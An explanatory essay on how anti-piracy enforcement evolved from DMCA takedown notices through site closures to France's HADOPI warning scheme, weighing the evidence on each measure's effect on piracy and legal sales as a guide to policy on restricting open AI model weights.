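# How anti-piracy enforcement grew from takedown notices to site blocking, and what its results imply for restricting AI model weights

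## What an enforcer has to stop, and how success is measured

Anti-piracy enforcement is the effort by copyright owners and governments to stop people copying and sharing films, music, books and other works without permission. Its main online tool dates from 1998, when the United States passed a law under which copyright owners can ask a website to remove an unauthorised copy. Since then, copyright owners have also sent warnings to users, sued internet providers, and won court orders requiring those providers to block particular websites. Piracy has continued throughout, and the European Commission's *Counterfeit and Piracy Watch List* (2025) puts it at 10.2 accesses per internet user per month in the EU. Some AI developers now publish their models for anyone to download, which raises the same question of whether law can keep people away from a file that is easy to copy.

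Copyright owners go to intermediaries, meaning any company between the person offering a copy and the person fetching it, rather than pursue every person who uploads or watches a film. Hughes (2024), in *Comparative Online Bad Guys*, explains why, using the legal scholar Peter Swire's distinction between "elephants" and "mice". Elephants are large companies with operations in a country, which cannot hide from its courts. Mice are small operators who reopen on another server, or move abroad, as soon as someone shuts them down. EU law lets copyright owners seek orders against an intermediary even if it is not itself liable. The IPKat's *Blocking application* (2020), a post on an intellectual-property blog, quotes the official reason, that intermediaries are often "best placed" to end the infringement.

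### Three routes from uploader to viewer

Someone who wants to share an unauthorised copy of a film can upload it to a cyberlocker, a cloud storage service that gives each file its own web link. The uploader posts the link on a forum, on social media or on a linking site, which sorts such links by title. A viewer finds the linking site through a search engine, follows the link and downloads the film. The cyberlocker, as the host, can delete the file. The search engine can drop the linking site from its results, the registrar that supplied the site's domain name can suspend it, and the viewer's internet provider can refuse to connect to either site. The European Commission adds to this list the advertising networks and payment services that provide such sites with their income.

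Deleting a file achieves little if the uploader can put it back. Copyright owners told the Commission that Rapidgator, a large cyberlocker, complies with takedown notices (formal requests to remove a specific copy) but does nothing to stop someone from uploading the same film again immediately. They reported detecting almost 100,000 infringing films, series and documentaries there in the first half of 2024. These are allegations from interested parties, and the Commission takes no position on them.

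With BitTorrent, no company has to store the film, because the system is peer-to-peer, meaning that users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another. The uploader keeps the film on an ordinary computer and publishes a small "torrent" file that identifies it. An index site, such as The Pirate Bay, lists these torrent files. The viewer downloads one and opens it in a program called a client, which collects the film from "seeders", the users who already offer it. The viewer's computer also offers its pieces to others, so each new viewer becomes a new source. An enforcer can go after the index site's host or registrar, but closing the index leaves the copies on users' computers. The remaining intermediary is the internet provider, which can block the index or act against a subscriber whose connection is sharing the film.

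A streaming site lets people watch a video without downloading it first. Its operator provides a catalogue and a video player, but the video is often stored on another company's server. Several sites may use the same library. The Commission's list, for example, links Fmovies, a streaming site that now appears to be offline, to more than 60 domains. The operator earns money from advertisements or subscriptions. An enforcer can approach the company that stores the video, the site's own host, its registrar, the advertising and payment firms, and the viewer's internet provider. Some pirate sites also use a reverse proxy, a service that sits between visitors and the site's real server and hides the server's location. A court could order the proxy company to act too, and that company may be the only intermediary that knows where the server is.

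Live sport is also pirated through streaming. Someone captures a broadcast and relays it during the match, often through an unlicensed subscription service that imitates cable television (IPTV, or internet protocol television). Enforcers have much less time to act than with other streams, because an order that takes effect the next morning protects almost nothing once the match is over.

### Addresses, names and detours

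All three routes rely on IP addresses, the numbers that networks use to deliver data. An internet provider gives each subscriber account an address, but Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* points out that several people may share that account. A copyright owner who records an address during a BitTorrent download of a film has therefore found a household or an office, but does not know who downloaded it.

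When someone types a website's name, a DNS resolver turns it into the site's numerical IP address. Internet providers usually run a resolver for their customers, and a court order can require a provider to set it to withhold a blocked site's address. The site stays online, and a resolver run by someone else will still return the address. *The Benefits and Costs of Website-Blocking Legislation* (Marcus, Bogucki and Griffith, 2026) puts the number of resolvers worldwide in the thousands.

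A VPN carries a user's traffic through another computer, often in another country. The internet provider can then see only a connection to the VPN, and the website receives the VPN's address instead of the user's. VPN companies have a commercial stake in this debate, and one of them, Nord Security, commissioned and supported the study by Marcus and colleagues.

Shared hosting causes a different problem, because one server with one IP address can hold the websites of many unrelated customers. Content delivery networks, which serve other companies' websites from computers around the world, do this on a very large scale and often change the addresses. An enforcer who blocks a pirate site's address may also cut off lawful sites that share it. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) calls this overblocking, and calls the opposite mistake, missing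 sites that the block should have covered, underblocking.

### Why AI weights enter the comparison

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, gives Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the models of DeepSeek and Mistral as examples. A model hub, such as Hugging Face, is a website that stores models for download, roughly as a cyberlocker does for films. Developers can also release models without a hub, as Mistral did when it distributed Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent.

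People compare model weights with pirated films partly because both are files that can be copied perfectly. Another reason is that a developer cannot take back released weights, even if a hub deletes them, according to the US government report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA, 2024). In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) uses the comparison to defend a ban on models that fail safety tests, arguing that governments outlaw copyright infringement even though some people will still infringe.

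### Four measures of success

Wendzel and colleagues distinguish eliminating content from preventing access to content that still exists. A takedown notice is meant to eliminate content, while a site-blocking order, which requires an intermediary to stop its customers from reaching a website, is meant to prevent access. Both sides in the piracy debate tend to discuss whether measures "work" without specifying which outcome they mean. At least four outcomes need to be measured separately: the number of copies available, the amount of piracy, legal purchases, and whether a determined person can still get access.

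The number of copies available is the hardest to know, and enforcers often report the number they removed instead. Chinese authorities reported that a 2023 campaign took down 2.44 million links and closed 2,390 websites and apps, but those totals don't measure how many links remained or came back. If the copyright owners are right about Rapidgator, removals there could rise every year while the supply of films stayed the same.

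The amount of piracy is how much people use unauthorised sources, which researchers usually measure by counting visits. The result depends heavily on which visits they count. Fredenslund, Giannini and Marks (2024), in *Study on the Effectiveness and the Legal and Technical Means of Implementing...*, cite Australian research in which visits to blocked sites fell by 68.7%, while use of the 250 most popular piracy sites, blocked or not, fell by 42%. The second figure is the better guide to total piracy because it can include displacement, the movement of users from a blocked source to another unauthorised one. It still leaves out anyone who moved to a source outside the 250.

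Even a broad count of piracy can miss some of it. Marcus and colleagues report that illegal viewing of films in the EU fell by about two thirds between the start of 2017 and the end of 2023, from an average of 2.6 monthly visits per internet user to 0.9. Those figures leave out IPTV, and the European Commission reports that IPTV piracy recently rose by 10%, so some of the fall could be people changing how they pirate. The figures are also averages, which presumably mix a few heavy users with many people who never pirate anything.

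Copyright owners ultimately care about legal purchases, which may not rise when piracy falls. A person who can no longer get a film free may pay for it or watch something else. Purchases can also rise without enforcement if the legal supply (the authorised ways to get the same content) becomes cheaper, wider or more convenient. In a 2023 survey by the EU's intellectual property office, 43% of people who used illegal sources said lower prices might lead them to stop. Many studies count subscriptions or visits to legal sites, which are only proxies for revenue.

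The last outcome is whether a determined person can still get the file. On well-known piracy sites, they usually can. The Pirate Bay is blocked in 22 jurisdictions and courts have punished its operators, yet the Commission's list records 23.3 million visits to its main address in February 2025. Marcus and colleagues describe blocking as a way to raise the cost of illegal consumption, which fairly describes its effect on a determined person. A film studio can tolerate this because it earns its money from the many people who will not make the effort. But if an AI model could help someone make a weapon, a single determined person who obtains it might be enough to cause the harm that enforcement is meant to prevent.

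These outcomes can diverge widely, as they did in Britain. In 2012 internet providers blocked The Pirate Bay. Its users turned to other pirate sites, proxies and VPNs, according to TorrentFreak's *Some Pirate Sites Received More Visitors After Being Blocked*, and Fredenslund and colleagues report that the block neither reduced total piracy nor increased legal use. In 2013 courts ordered blocks on 19 more sites, and this time piracy fell and legal use rose. The later blocks achieved this without removing the copies or stopping viewers who were willing to look for a way around them, and The Pirate Bay remained online throughout. Fredenslund heads a Danish copyright owners' group and one co-author advises the Italian regulator that issues blocking orders, so both have an interest in the result, but the study does report that the 2012 block failed.

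### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Piracy may fall after a block for other reasons, such as the launch of a new streaming service in the same month. Many of the better studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

The following numbers are invented. Before a block, people who use the targeted sites make 10 visits a month to legal services, and afterwards they make 11. Over the same period, people whom the block does not affect go from 10 visits to 10.2. The second group's rise of 0.2 is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the researcher subtracts it:

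(11 − 10) − (10.2 − 10) = 0.8

The estimated effect is 0.8 visits a month, or 8% of the original 10. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 10%.

The subtraction isolates the block's effect only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the block. If a streaming service cut its prices at the same time, and heavy pirates responded more strongly than other people did, the estimate would wrongly attribute part of the price cut's effect to the block. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the block, but not whether they would have continued to do so without it.

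We also can't work out how much piracy fell from an 8% rise in legal use alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the affected group had been making 40 piracy visits a month. If each of the 0.8 extra legal visits replaced one piracy visit, piracy fell by 2%. If the group gave up 20 piracy visits and mostly found other things to do with the time, piracy fell by half, and legal use still rose by 8%. The same limit applies to the 8.1% rise in legal use that Fredenslund and colleagues cite for a set of blocks in India.

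### The measures by date

According to Hughes, courts in over fifty jurisdictions had issued blocking orders by spring 2025. The table gives only the main steps. Its American dates after 1998 come from ITIF's *A Decade After SOPA/PIPA, It’s Time to Revisit Website Blocking* (2022), TorrentFreak's *MPA Shares Pirate Site Blocking ‘Best Practices’ at WIPO Meeting* and AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). The date of the last British order comes from the film studios' trade association, MPA (2026).

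| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 1998 | Digital Millennium Copyright Act (United States) |
| 2000 | E-Commerce Directive (EU) |
| 2001 | InfoSoc Directive (EU) |
| 2006 | First blocking order against an internet provider (Denmark) |
| 2009 | HADOPI law (France) |
| 2012 | SOPA and PIPA, bills dropped (United States) |
| 2012 | Pirate Bay blocking order (United Kingdom) |
| 2019 | Digital Single Market Directive (EU) |
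| 2024 | Piracy Shield (Italy) |
| January 2025 | FADPA, bill announced (United States) |
| March 2026 | *Cox v. Sony*, Supreme Court ruling (United States) |
| May 2026 | "Omnibus" blocking order (United Kingdom) |

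## Removing copies at the source: takedown notices and site closures

In the late 1990s, American copyright owners wanted internet companies to be liable for what users put online in the same way as publishers, while the companies replied that nobody could check millions of posts as an editor checks a magazine (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, 2016). Congress settled the matter in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, a compromise that the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls a "grand bargain". A service that meets the section's conditions does not have to pay damages for its users' infringement, a protection known as a safe harbour. In return, it helps owners remove infringing copies.

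### The notice procedure

Section 512 protects four activities, each under its own conditions. The table follows the statute's text in govinfo's *Title 17*, the official edition of US copyright law.

| What the service does | Example | Must it act on takedown notices? | Must it restore material after a counter-notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries traffic | Internet provider | No | No |
| Keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery | Caching service | Only once the original is offline or a court has ordered its removal | No |
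| Stores files for users | Cyberlocker, video platform, model hub | Yes | Yes |
| Links to other sites | Search engine | Yes | No |

An internet provider that only carries traffic has no file to delete, so notices can do little about BitTorrent. All four kinds of service must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, a condition that figured in the litigation behind *Cox v. Sony*.

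Sending a takedown notice does not require going to court, hiring a lawyer or registering the copyright, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*. The notice must include a signature and contact details, name the copyrighted work, and identify the infringing material precisely enough for the service to find it, often by giving its web address. The sender must also state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and confirm that the notice is accurate. The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to act for the copyright owner, so someone who represents a film studio but names the wrong file does not commit perjury.

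A host that receives a valid notice must remove the material "expeditiously". The statute sets no specific deadline, and the Copyright Office expects larger services to act faster than small ones. The host must then tell the user who uploaded the material. A user who believes the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice. It must include the user's name, address and telephone number, which the host passes on to the complainant, and the user must accept the authority of a US federal court. The host then waits 10 to 14 business days before restoring the material, even if the complainant never replies, and does not restore it if the complainant sues the user first.

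A host risks more by ignoring a valid notice than by removing a lawful file. If it ignores the notice, it can lose the safe harbour and face copyright damages. If it removes a lawful file in good faith, the statute protects it from the user's claims as long as it follows the counter-notice steps. Search engines don't have to follow those steps, because the restoration rule covers only material that a host stores for its own users. Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen services and notice senders, and found that services tended to remove material in doubtful cases rather than risk the company over someone else's file.

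Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false claim in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the damages and legal fees of those harmed by it. Knowledge is hard to prove, because a company whose software matched the wrong file can say it believed the match.

### Why copies come back

A notice covers only the copy it identifies. If another user uploads the same film to the same host an hour later, the owner has to find the new copy and send a new notice. The Copyright Office warns owners that a work which reappears after removal may be a "different instance" of infringement. The statute also lets a service keep its safe harbour without monitoring its users or searching for infringing files.

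One reason for this rule is that a host often can't tell from a file whether the uploader has a licence. It also can't easily tell whether a film clip in a review is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as criticism. But software has made other checks easy. A host can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and refuse later uploads that produce the same code. Hashes catch only exact copies, so some hosts also use fingerprinting, which compares the picture or sound and can recognise an altered copy. Copyright owners call this lasting removal "staydown". Some large services provide it voluntarily or under private agreements, but section 512 does not require it.

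A simple calculation shows why owners want it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host holds one copy of a film at a time. Each copy stays up for *U* hours before the host removes it, and a replacement appears after a gap of *G* hours. The share of the time during which the film is available is

availability = U / (U + G)

If each copy of a film stays up for 24 hours and a new one appears 6 hours after it is removed, the film is available for 24 of every 30 hours, or 80% of the time. If the host removes each copy after one hour, availability falls to 1/7, or about 14%, so copyright owners have good reason to demand fast removal.

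Faster removal requires more notices. A 30-hour cycle takes 24 notices in a 30-day month, while a 7-hour cycle takes about 103. Someone who saw only the number of notices might conclude that piracy had quadrupled, although the film had become much harder to find.

Fast removal also helps less when there are many hosts. Suppose that ten hosts each remove their copy of a film after an hour, and that a replacement appears there six hours later, independently of the other hosts. All ten copies are offline at once (6/7)¹⁰, or about 21%, of the time. The film is therefore available somewhere about 79% of the time, almost the same as with one slow host.

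Staydown instead lengthens the time between a removal and the next upload. If a filter delays the next copy by 30 days rather than 6 hours, a copy is available on that host for 24 of every 744 hours, or about 3% of the time, even if each removal still takes a full day. An owner who had to choose between faster removal and a filter would do better with the filter, except for live sport, where a day's delay in removing the first copy is already too long.

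### Billions of requests

Large copyright owners now hire companies whose software searches for copies and sends the notices. Google received only 734 notices in the three and a half years from March 2002, according to a research review by CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow. One notice can list many web addresses (URLs), so Google's more recent figures count URLs instead. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports more than five billion for 2025, or about 14 million a day.

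Google's transparency report has shown a running total of 17.9 billion URLs since early May 2026, when the public page stopped updating. Van der Sar found another 3.4 billion in the underlying data, which brings the total to about 21.3 billion (*Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*).

These figures count requests, and many requests remove nothing. In 2025 Google removed about 54% of the reported URLs from its search results. Another 35% were not in its index, 8% repeated earlier requests, and Google took no action on the remaining 3%. The senders' software had predicted some of the unindexed URLs before Google found them. Google puts these on a list to keep them out of later results, which is a limited form of staydown for web addresses. Even a successful request removes only the search result, and the page stays online.

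A single sender also accounts for much of the growth. Link-Busters, which works for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of the URLs in 2025, and the three most targeted domains all belong to Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books. The total therefore reflects one industry's campaign against a few sites more than the amount of piracy. TorrentFreak's *Google's Piracy Purge* adds that Google probably indexes hundreds of trillions of pages, so a few billion URLs make little difference.

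Google says its teams carefully review each valid notice, but TorrentFreak reasons that software must approve most of them, since they arrive at close to 10,000 URLs a minute. For the first half of 2026, Microsoft counted only requests that met the formal requirements, and Bing accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million URLs in them. This high acceptance rate could mean either that the notices were accurate or that the checks were light.

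### How often notices are wrong

Measuring the accuracy of takedown requests requires comparing them with the pages they target. Urban and colleagues did this with records from Lumen, a public archive to which Google and a few other companies send the notices they receive. They drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from the archive's 108.3 million for May to October 2013, and examined each one by hand with a team of trained law students.

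In 4.2% of the sample, the targeted material clearly did not match the work that the sender claimed to own. At that rate, the whole archive would contain about 4.5 million mismatched requests. In one notice, BPI, the British record industry's association, asked Google to remove a song by the singer Usher but pointed to the film *House of Usher*. Some senders also had not updated their software. MarkMonitor, a large enforcement company, was still sending tens of thousands of requests about file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012.

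A much larger share, 28.4%, raised questions about their validity. In the sample, 15.4% of requests might not have met the statute's requirements, mainly because they did not properly identify the work or the material. Another 7.3% involved a possible fair use, and 2.3% rested on something other than copyright. A lawyer who investigated these requests might find many of them valid, so the 28.4% is not an error rate.

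Requests from individuals and small businesses were more often questionable than those from the big automated senders. In a second random sample, of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, but without that sender the share was still 36.8%.

The study probably undercounts mistakes in the notices it covers. In 26% of the main sample, the targeted material was gone when a reviewer looked, and the researchers assumed those requests were valid unless something suggested otherwise. Google also withheld duplicates and some of the requests it had refused. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search and none concerned YouTube, so the rates may not hold for hosts. Google helped fund the study, but the researchers say it neither directed the work nor saw the results before publication. A post on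 a University of Akron blog called the study overblown and its data incomplete.

The data are also 13 years old. TorrentFreak says Link-Busters has a good record because it concentrates on a small group of pirate sites, so a new sample might well contain fewer mismatches. Even so, if only 1% of the 2.7 billion URLs that Google removed from its results in 2025 were mistakes, it would have wrongly removed 27 million.

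Some false notices are deliberate. *Fake DMCA Complaints Keep Erasing Real Pages From Google* (Southern, 2026) reports that such complaints can remove live pages before anyone resolves the dispute. Google does catch some abuses. It says it refused a request from a woman who wanted links to court proceedings removed because she claimed her name was copyrightable, and another from a company that objected to an employee's blog posts about unfair treatment.

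Congress intended counter-notices as the remedy for wrongful removals, but Urban and colleagues found none in either sample, and the services they interviewed called the process impractical. The researchers recommended requiring senders to swear that the material infringes, not just that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner. They also recommended letting hosts restore material without the ten-day wait and keeping filtering and staydown voluntary.

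The Copyright Office was more sympathetic to copyright owners in its own review of section 512, published in May 2020, which concluded that the balance Congress had intended had tilted against them. But the Office did not propose replacing the system, and it advised Congress to study staydown and site blocking much further before adopting either. Owners had by then spent two decades sending notices about copies that kept returning, but the Office did not think this alone justified compulsory filtering.

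### What notices achieve

Few studies connect takedown notices to sales. In the best-known, *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?* (2016), the economist Imke Reimers studied books whose publisher had hired a company to find unauthorised copies online and get them removed. Using difference-in-differences, Reimers estimated that this protection raised e-book sales by at least 14%, with no clear effect on printed books. The contrast is plausible, since a free e-book is a much closer substitute for a paid e-book than for a paperback. The result suggests that removal can raise sales even if copies return, because some readers will buy a book when the first few links they try don't work. The data predate Anna's Archive, however, and the gain may be smaller now that this one search engine leads to so many pirated books.

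A more recent study, *Binge, Bot, Repeat* (Gyawali, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), measured removals rather than sales. It looked at Telegram, a messaging service where people can run public channels and share large files. Between February and April 2026, the researchers' software checked about 249,000 newly discovered channels. It identified 802 distributing pirated films or series, and followed their links to 299 more. The researchers reported all 1,101 to Telegram and sent evidence to 17 American production companies whose titles appeared in them.

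Within two weeks of the reports, 524 of the channels (47.6%) had become inaccessible. Of the 108 reported bots (automated accounts that deliver files or direct users to other channels), 71 had also become inaccessible. Established channels were about as likely to disappear as new ones. Of the 802 new channels, which had a median age of about four days, 49% went offline, compared with 45% of the channels they linked to, which had a median age of 102 days and many more subscribers. Telegram also removed more than 15,000 individual posts from some of the channels that survived.

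It is less clear how much of this resulted from the reports. Telegram confirmed acting against 309 of the 524 channels, or 28% of all reported channels. The operators may have closed some of the other 215 themselves. Gyawali and colleagues think this unlikely because piracy channels often last for years, but they reported no comparison group of channels that they had found and left alone. Earlier in the same study, 184 of 642 posts directing users to another channel contained links that no longer worked, so channels do disappear without a report from these researchers.

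The study also did not measure how quickly replacements appeared, which is the gap *G* in the calculation above. Operators do prepare for removal. In the study's larger dataset, 232 channels advertised a backup channel that subscribers could join in advance, and some bots served several channels, so a new channel could direct its users to the same files. A channel that has already moved its subscribers to a backup loses very little when its address is removed. Removing a shared bot may do more damage, because several channels can stop working at the same time.

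### Closing a whole site

Police can also go after the operator and shut down the whole service. Economists have studied three large closures: kino.to in Germany in 2011, Megaupload in 2012, and MegafilmesHD in Brazil in 2015. Megaupload was a cyberlocker that stored the files itself, so closing it cut off access to a huge number of copies at once. The other two were linking sites, and closing them left the films on other companies' servers.

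American authorities shut down Megaupload in January 2012, and police in New Zealand arrested its owners. Danaher and Smith (2014) compared countries where Megaupload had been popular with countries where fewer people used it. They estimated that the closure raised digital film sales by 6.5% to 8.5% over the following 18 weeks. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025), a study of Brazil, cites this result. Some of the gain may have come from other sites' reactions. Urban and colleagues note that FileSonic, another cyberlocker, stopped offering file sharing soon afterwards, and that BTjunkie, a torrent index, closed voluntarily. A takedown notice is unlikely to frighten competitors in this way. The benefits were also uneven, as a separate study cited by Danaher and colleagues found that cinema revenue shifted from smaller films to blockbusters.

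The closure of kino.to achieved much less. Aguiar, Peukert and Claussen (2018) used web browsing records to show that piracy fell only briefly, because users soon moved to other unauthorised sites. Legal viewing did not rise. The closure also replaced one dominant site with several smaller ones, which would make the next police operation harder.

Brazilian federal police raided MegafilmesHD, a Portuguese-language site with about 150,000 links and 60 million visits a month, on 18 November 2015. Danaher and colleagues had browsing data for 2,557 Brazilians from three months before the raid to three months after it. They could not compare regions because the whole country lost the site at the same time, so they used a form of difference-in-differences that compared people by how much they had used the site. About 60% of the panel had not visited it in the three months before the raid and served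 as the control group. The heaviest users were the most exposed to its closure.

The closure increased affected users' visits to other linking sites by 20% and the time they spent there by 61%. Their visits to Netflix rose by 6% and their time on it by 11%. The researchers found no significant move to cyberlockers or BitTorrent sites. Among people who had not visited Netflix before the raid, those who had used MegafilmesHD more were more likely to start afterwards. This suggests that some became new subscribers, although the data record visits rather than payments.

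Displacement was therefore substantial but incomplete. The study's averages imply that the time each person spent on all the piracy sites it tracked, including MegafilmesHD, fell from about 89 minutes a month to 55, while the number of visits fell by about 11%. These before-and-after figures don't isolate the closure's effect. Unemployed users added less time on Netflix than other people did, which hints that price kept some of them from switching. But the researchers tested many subgroups without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat such differences as suggestive. Their research group receives funding from the film studios' trade association.

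Danaher and colleagues suggest that legal viewing rose in Brazil but not in Germany because MegafilmesHD was more prominent than kino.to. About 40% of their panel had used MegafilmesHD, while 17% of users in the kino.to study had used that site. The legal alternatives differed too. Netflix already dominated subscription video in Brazil in 2015, but did not launch in Germany until 2014, three years after kino.to closed. With so few closures to compare, the data cannot show which difference mattered more.

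It is also unclear how long the gains lasted. In Brazil, the increase in visits to other piracy sites shrank over the three months after the raid, perhaps because people had tried several replacements and then settled on one. The monthly estimates for Netflix visits are too imprecise to show whether that increase also shrank.

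## Warning and penalising users: France's HADOPI scheme

Neither takedown notices nor site closures do much about BitTorrent, because the copies are on users' own computers. In 2009 France tried to deter those users with a graduated response, a scheme that sends an accused user a series of warnings and then a penalty. It created an agency to run the scheme, known by its French initials, HADOPI, and people also use that name for the law and the scheme. Arcom, the French broadcasting and internet regulator, took over the agency's work on 1 January 2022.

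### From an IP address to a prosecutor

Copyright owners' organisations start the process by watching peer-to-peer networks and recording the IP addresses of connections that offer protected works, along with the titles and file names. They send these records to Arcom, which asks the internet provider to identify the subscriber. The provider supplies a name, postal and email addresses, and telephone numbers.

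Identifying subscribers became harder when internet providers ran short of IP addresses and began assigning the same one to several customers. By 2021 providers could identify the subscriber for only 59% of addresses, according to Arcom's *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage* (2025), a report to the National Assembly. A law passed that year let the regulator also collect the source port, a number that distinguishes connections sharing an address. By 2025 the rate had risen to 91%.

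Arcom first warns the subscriber by email. If it detects infringement on the same connection again within six months, it can send a second warning by registered letter or another method that proves delivery. If there is a further infringement within a year of the second warning, Arcom tells the subscriber that prosecution is possible and may refer the case to a public prosecutor, according to *Protecting copyright from piracy*, a summary by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The subscriber has 15 days to comment and can ask for a hearing.

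The usual charge is gross negligence, not copyright infringement. French law requires everyone with an internet connection to prevent its use for copyright infringement. A subscriber who fails to do so despite the warnings risks a fine of up to €1,500, or €7,500 for a company. Infringement itself is a much more serious offence, punishable by up to three years in prison and a €300,000 fine, but investigators must first identify the infringer.

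An IP address does not identify a person, but a negligence charge doesn't require prosecutors to prove who was at the keyboard. The monitors' records show that someone used the connection to share a film, and the warnings show that the subscriber knew about the problem. The drawback is that a parent can be punished for a teenager's downloads, or a café owner for a customer's.

### Disconnection needs a judge

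The law that Parliament passed in May 2009 would have let HADOPI penalise persistent offenders without going to court, including by suspending their internet access. In June, the Constitutional Council, which checks whether French laws comply with the constitution, rejected the main part of the law. It held that freedom of communication includes the freedom to use online services, and that Parliament could not give an administrative agency the power to take that freedom away.

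Parliament responded with a second law, which left the warnings to HADOPI but had the criminal courts impose the penalties. A judge could suspend a subscriber's connection for up to a month (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014, *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*). In July 2013, the government abolished suspension for negligent subscribers by decree but kept the fine.

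The Council's decision also limited how many people the scheme could punish, because each fine requires a case file, a prosecutor and a court. Software can send a million warning emails without any of these.

### Millions of warnings, few fines

From October 2010 to about the end of 2013, HADOPI sent 2.4 million first warnings, 250,000 second warnings and fewer than a thousand third warnings, according to *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014). By December 2013, only 54 cases had led to legal action, or about one for every 44,000 first warnings.

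The table shows these early figures alongside Arcom's more recent ones. The early cost is an estimate from press reports that Danaher and colleagues cite.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from copyright owners | More than 14 million (2018) | 2.3 million (2024) |
| Warnings | 2.4 million first warnings (2010 to about 2013) | Tens of thousands a year |
| Cases reaching the justice system | 54 legal actions (to December 2013) | About 1,400 files a year |
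| Outcomes reported back to Arcom | 838 (2023) | 999 (2024) |
| Annual cost | About €12 million (2012) | €1.33 million (2024) |

The two costs are not directly comparable because HADOPI was a separate agency that also ran education campaigns, while the 2024 figure covers only graduated response at Arcom, a much larger regulator. Graduated response took 59% of Arcom's anti-piracy spending that year. About €413,000 went to internet providers, which the law requires Arcom to compensate for identifying subscribers.

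Slightly fewer than half of the 999 outcomes in 2024 were financial penalties, and the rest were dismissals or alternatives to prosecution. The scheme therefore cost more than €2,600 per financial penalty, which is above the maximum fine for an individual. It makes financial sense only if the warnings, or the publicity about them, change what people do.

### A rise in iTunes sales

Danaher, Smith, Telang and Chen looked for such a change in music sales, using weekly iTunes figures from the four largest record labels for July 2008 to May 2011. They compared France with the five other European countries where iTunes sold most: Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. Before March 2009, French sales had followed the same trend as sales in those countries.

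The researchers used difference-in-differences on the logarithm of sales, so that the estimate would be a percentage and large countries would not dominate. Their main estimate for France was 0.203, which converts as follows:

e^0.203 − 1 ≈ 0.225

French track sales after March 2009 were thus about 22.5% higher than the trend elsewhere would have predicted. The labels sold 491,000 tracks a week in France instead of an expected 401,000. Allowing each country its own long-term trend raised the estimate to about 25%, and album sales rose by a similar amount. Danaher and colleagues estimated that HADOPI added €13.8 million a year to French iTunes revenue, assuming that independent labels gained as much as the large ones.

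Only France had the law, so a chance jump in French sales could have produced the same result. To test this, the researchers repeated the calculation for five other countries, pretending each time that the country had passed the law. The French increase stood out from the five false ones by more than chance would normally explain, although five comparisons are not many.

They also checked whether sales rose most where piracy was most common. The estimated increase was 30% for rap and hip hop, 17% for rock and pop, and 7% for a group of less-pirated genres that included classical and jazz. This is the pattern one would expect if pirates had started buying music. But the genre data came from only two labels, and the differences between genres were not statistically significant. The 30% estimate was so imprecise that the true effect on rap and hip hop could have been zero.

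### What happened in March 2009?

In March 2009, French sales began to rise relative to those in the comparison countries, just as the bill reached the National Assembly and searches for "HADOPI" jumped. The law took effect only in October, and the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010. No court had imposed a penalty by May 2011, when the data end. If HADOPI caused the increase, it did so mainly through public debate before the law was enforced.

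Danaher and colleagues find this plausible, since people may not have known whether the law was already in force. They chose 30 March 2009 as their starting date because public awareness had risen by then. But anything else that boosted French music sales that spring would look like an effect of HADOPI.

The newspaper Le Monde suggested that the cause might be the iPhone, whose owners are likely to buy from iTunes. In a blog post, Danaher, Smith and Telang replied that iPhone sales would matter only if they had grown faster in France than in the comparison countries. Ownership of Apple's mobile devices had grown at nearly the same rate. It had grown most in Spain, where iTunes sales showed no clear gain over the other countries. This answers Le Monde well but does not rule out other causes.

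In the same post, the researchers wrote that their results do not conclusively establish that HADOPI caused the increase, though they consider it the most reasonable explanation. They could not say whether the increase would last, or whether an education campaign without penalties would have worked as well. They also could not say whether the law was good, because they had not measured its full costs or its effect on people's rights. They warned against using the study to predict the effect of site blocking.

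Record companies supplied the sales data. IFPI, the recording industry's international association, paid Danaher to present the results to it and write a non-technical version for internal use. The paper discloses these payments, and its authors say they did the research independently. The industry had an interest in the answer, so a study with other data would be useful.

### Did fear of getting caught stop anyone?

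Arnold and colleagues used a polling company's May 2012 survey of 2,000 French internet users, chosen to match the online population by age, sex, occupation and location. About 22% said they downloaded illegally through peer-to-peer networks, and 30% said they used other illegal sources, such as direct-download sites. Some did both.

The researchers began with a model of someone who weighs the benefits of piracy against the risk. After a warning, this person gives up peer-to-peer if

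extra benefit of peer-to-peer ≤ perceived chance of being caught again × fine

The extra benefit is how much more a person values peer-to-peer than their other options, including illegal ones that nobody monitors. In an invented example, someone expects a 2% chance each year of a €1,500 fine, which is an expected cost of €30 a year. If they value peer-to-peer at €50 a year more than the alternatives, they keep using it. If a good, unmonitored pirate streaming site reduces that extra benefit to €10, they switch to pirating from that site.

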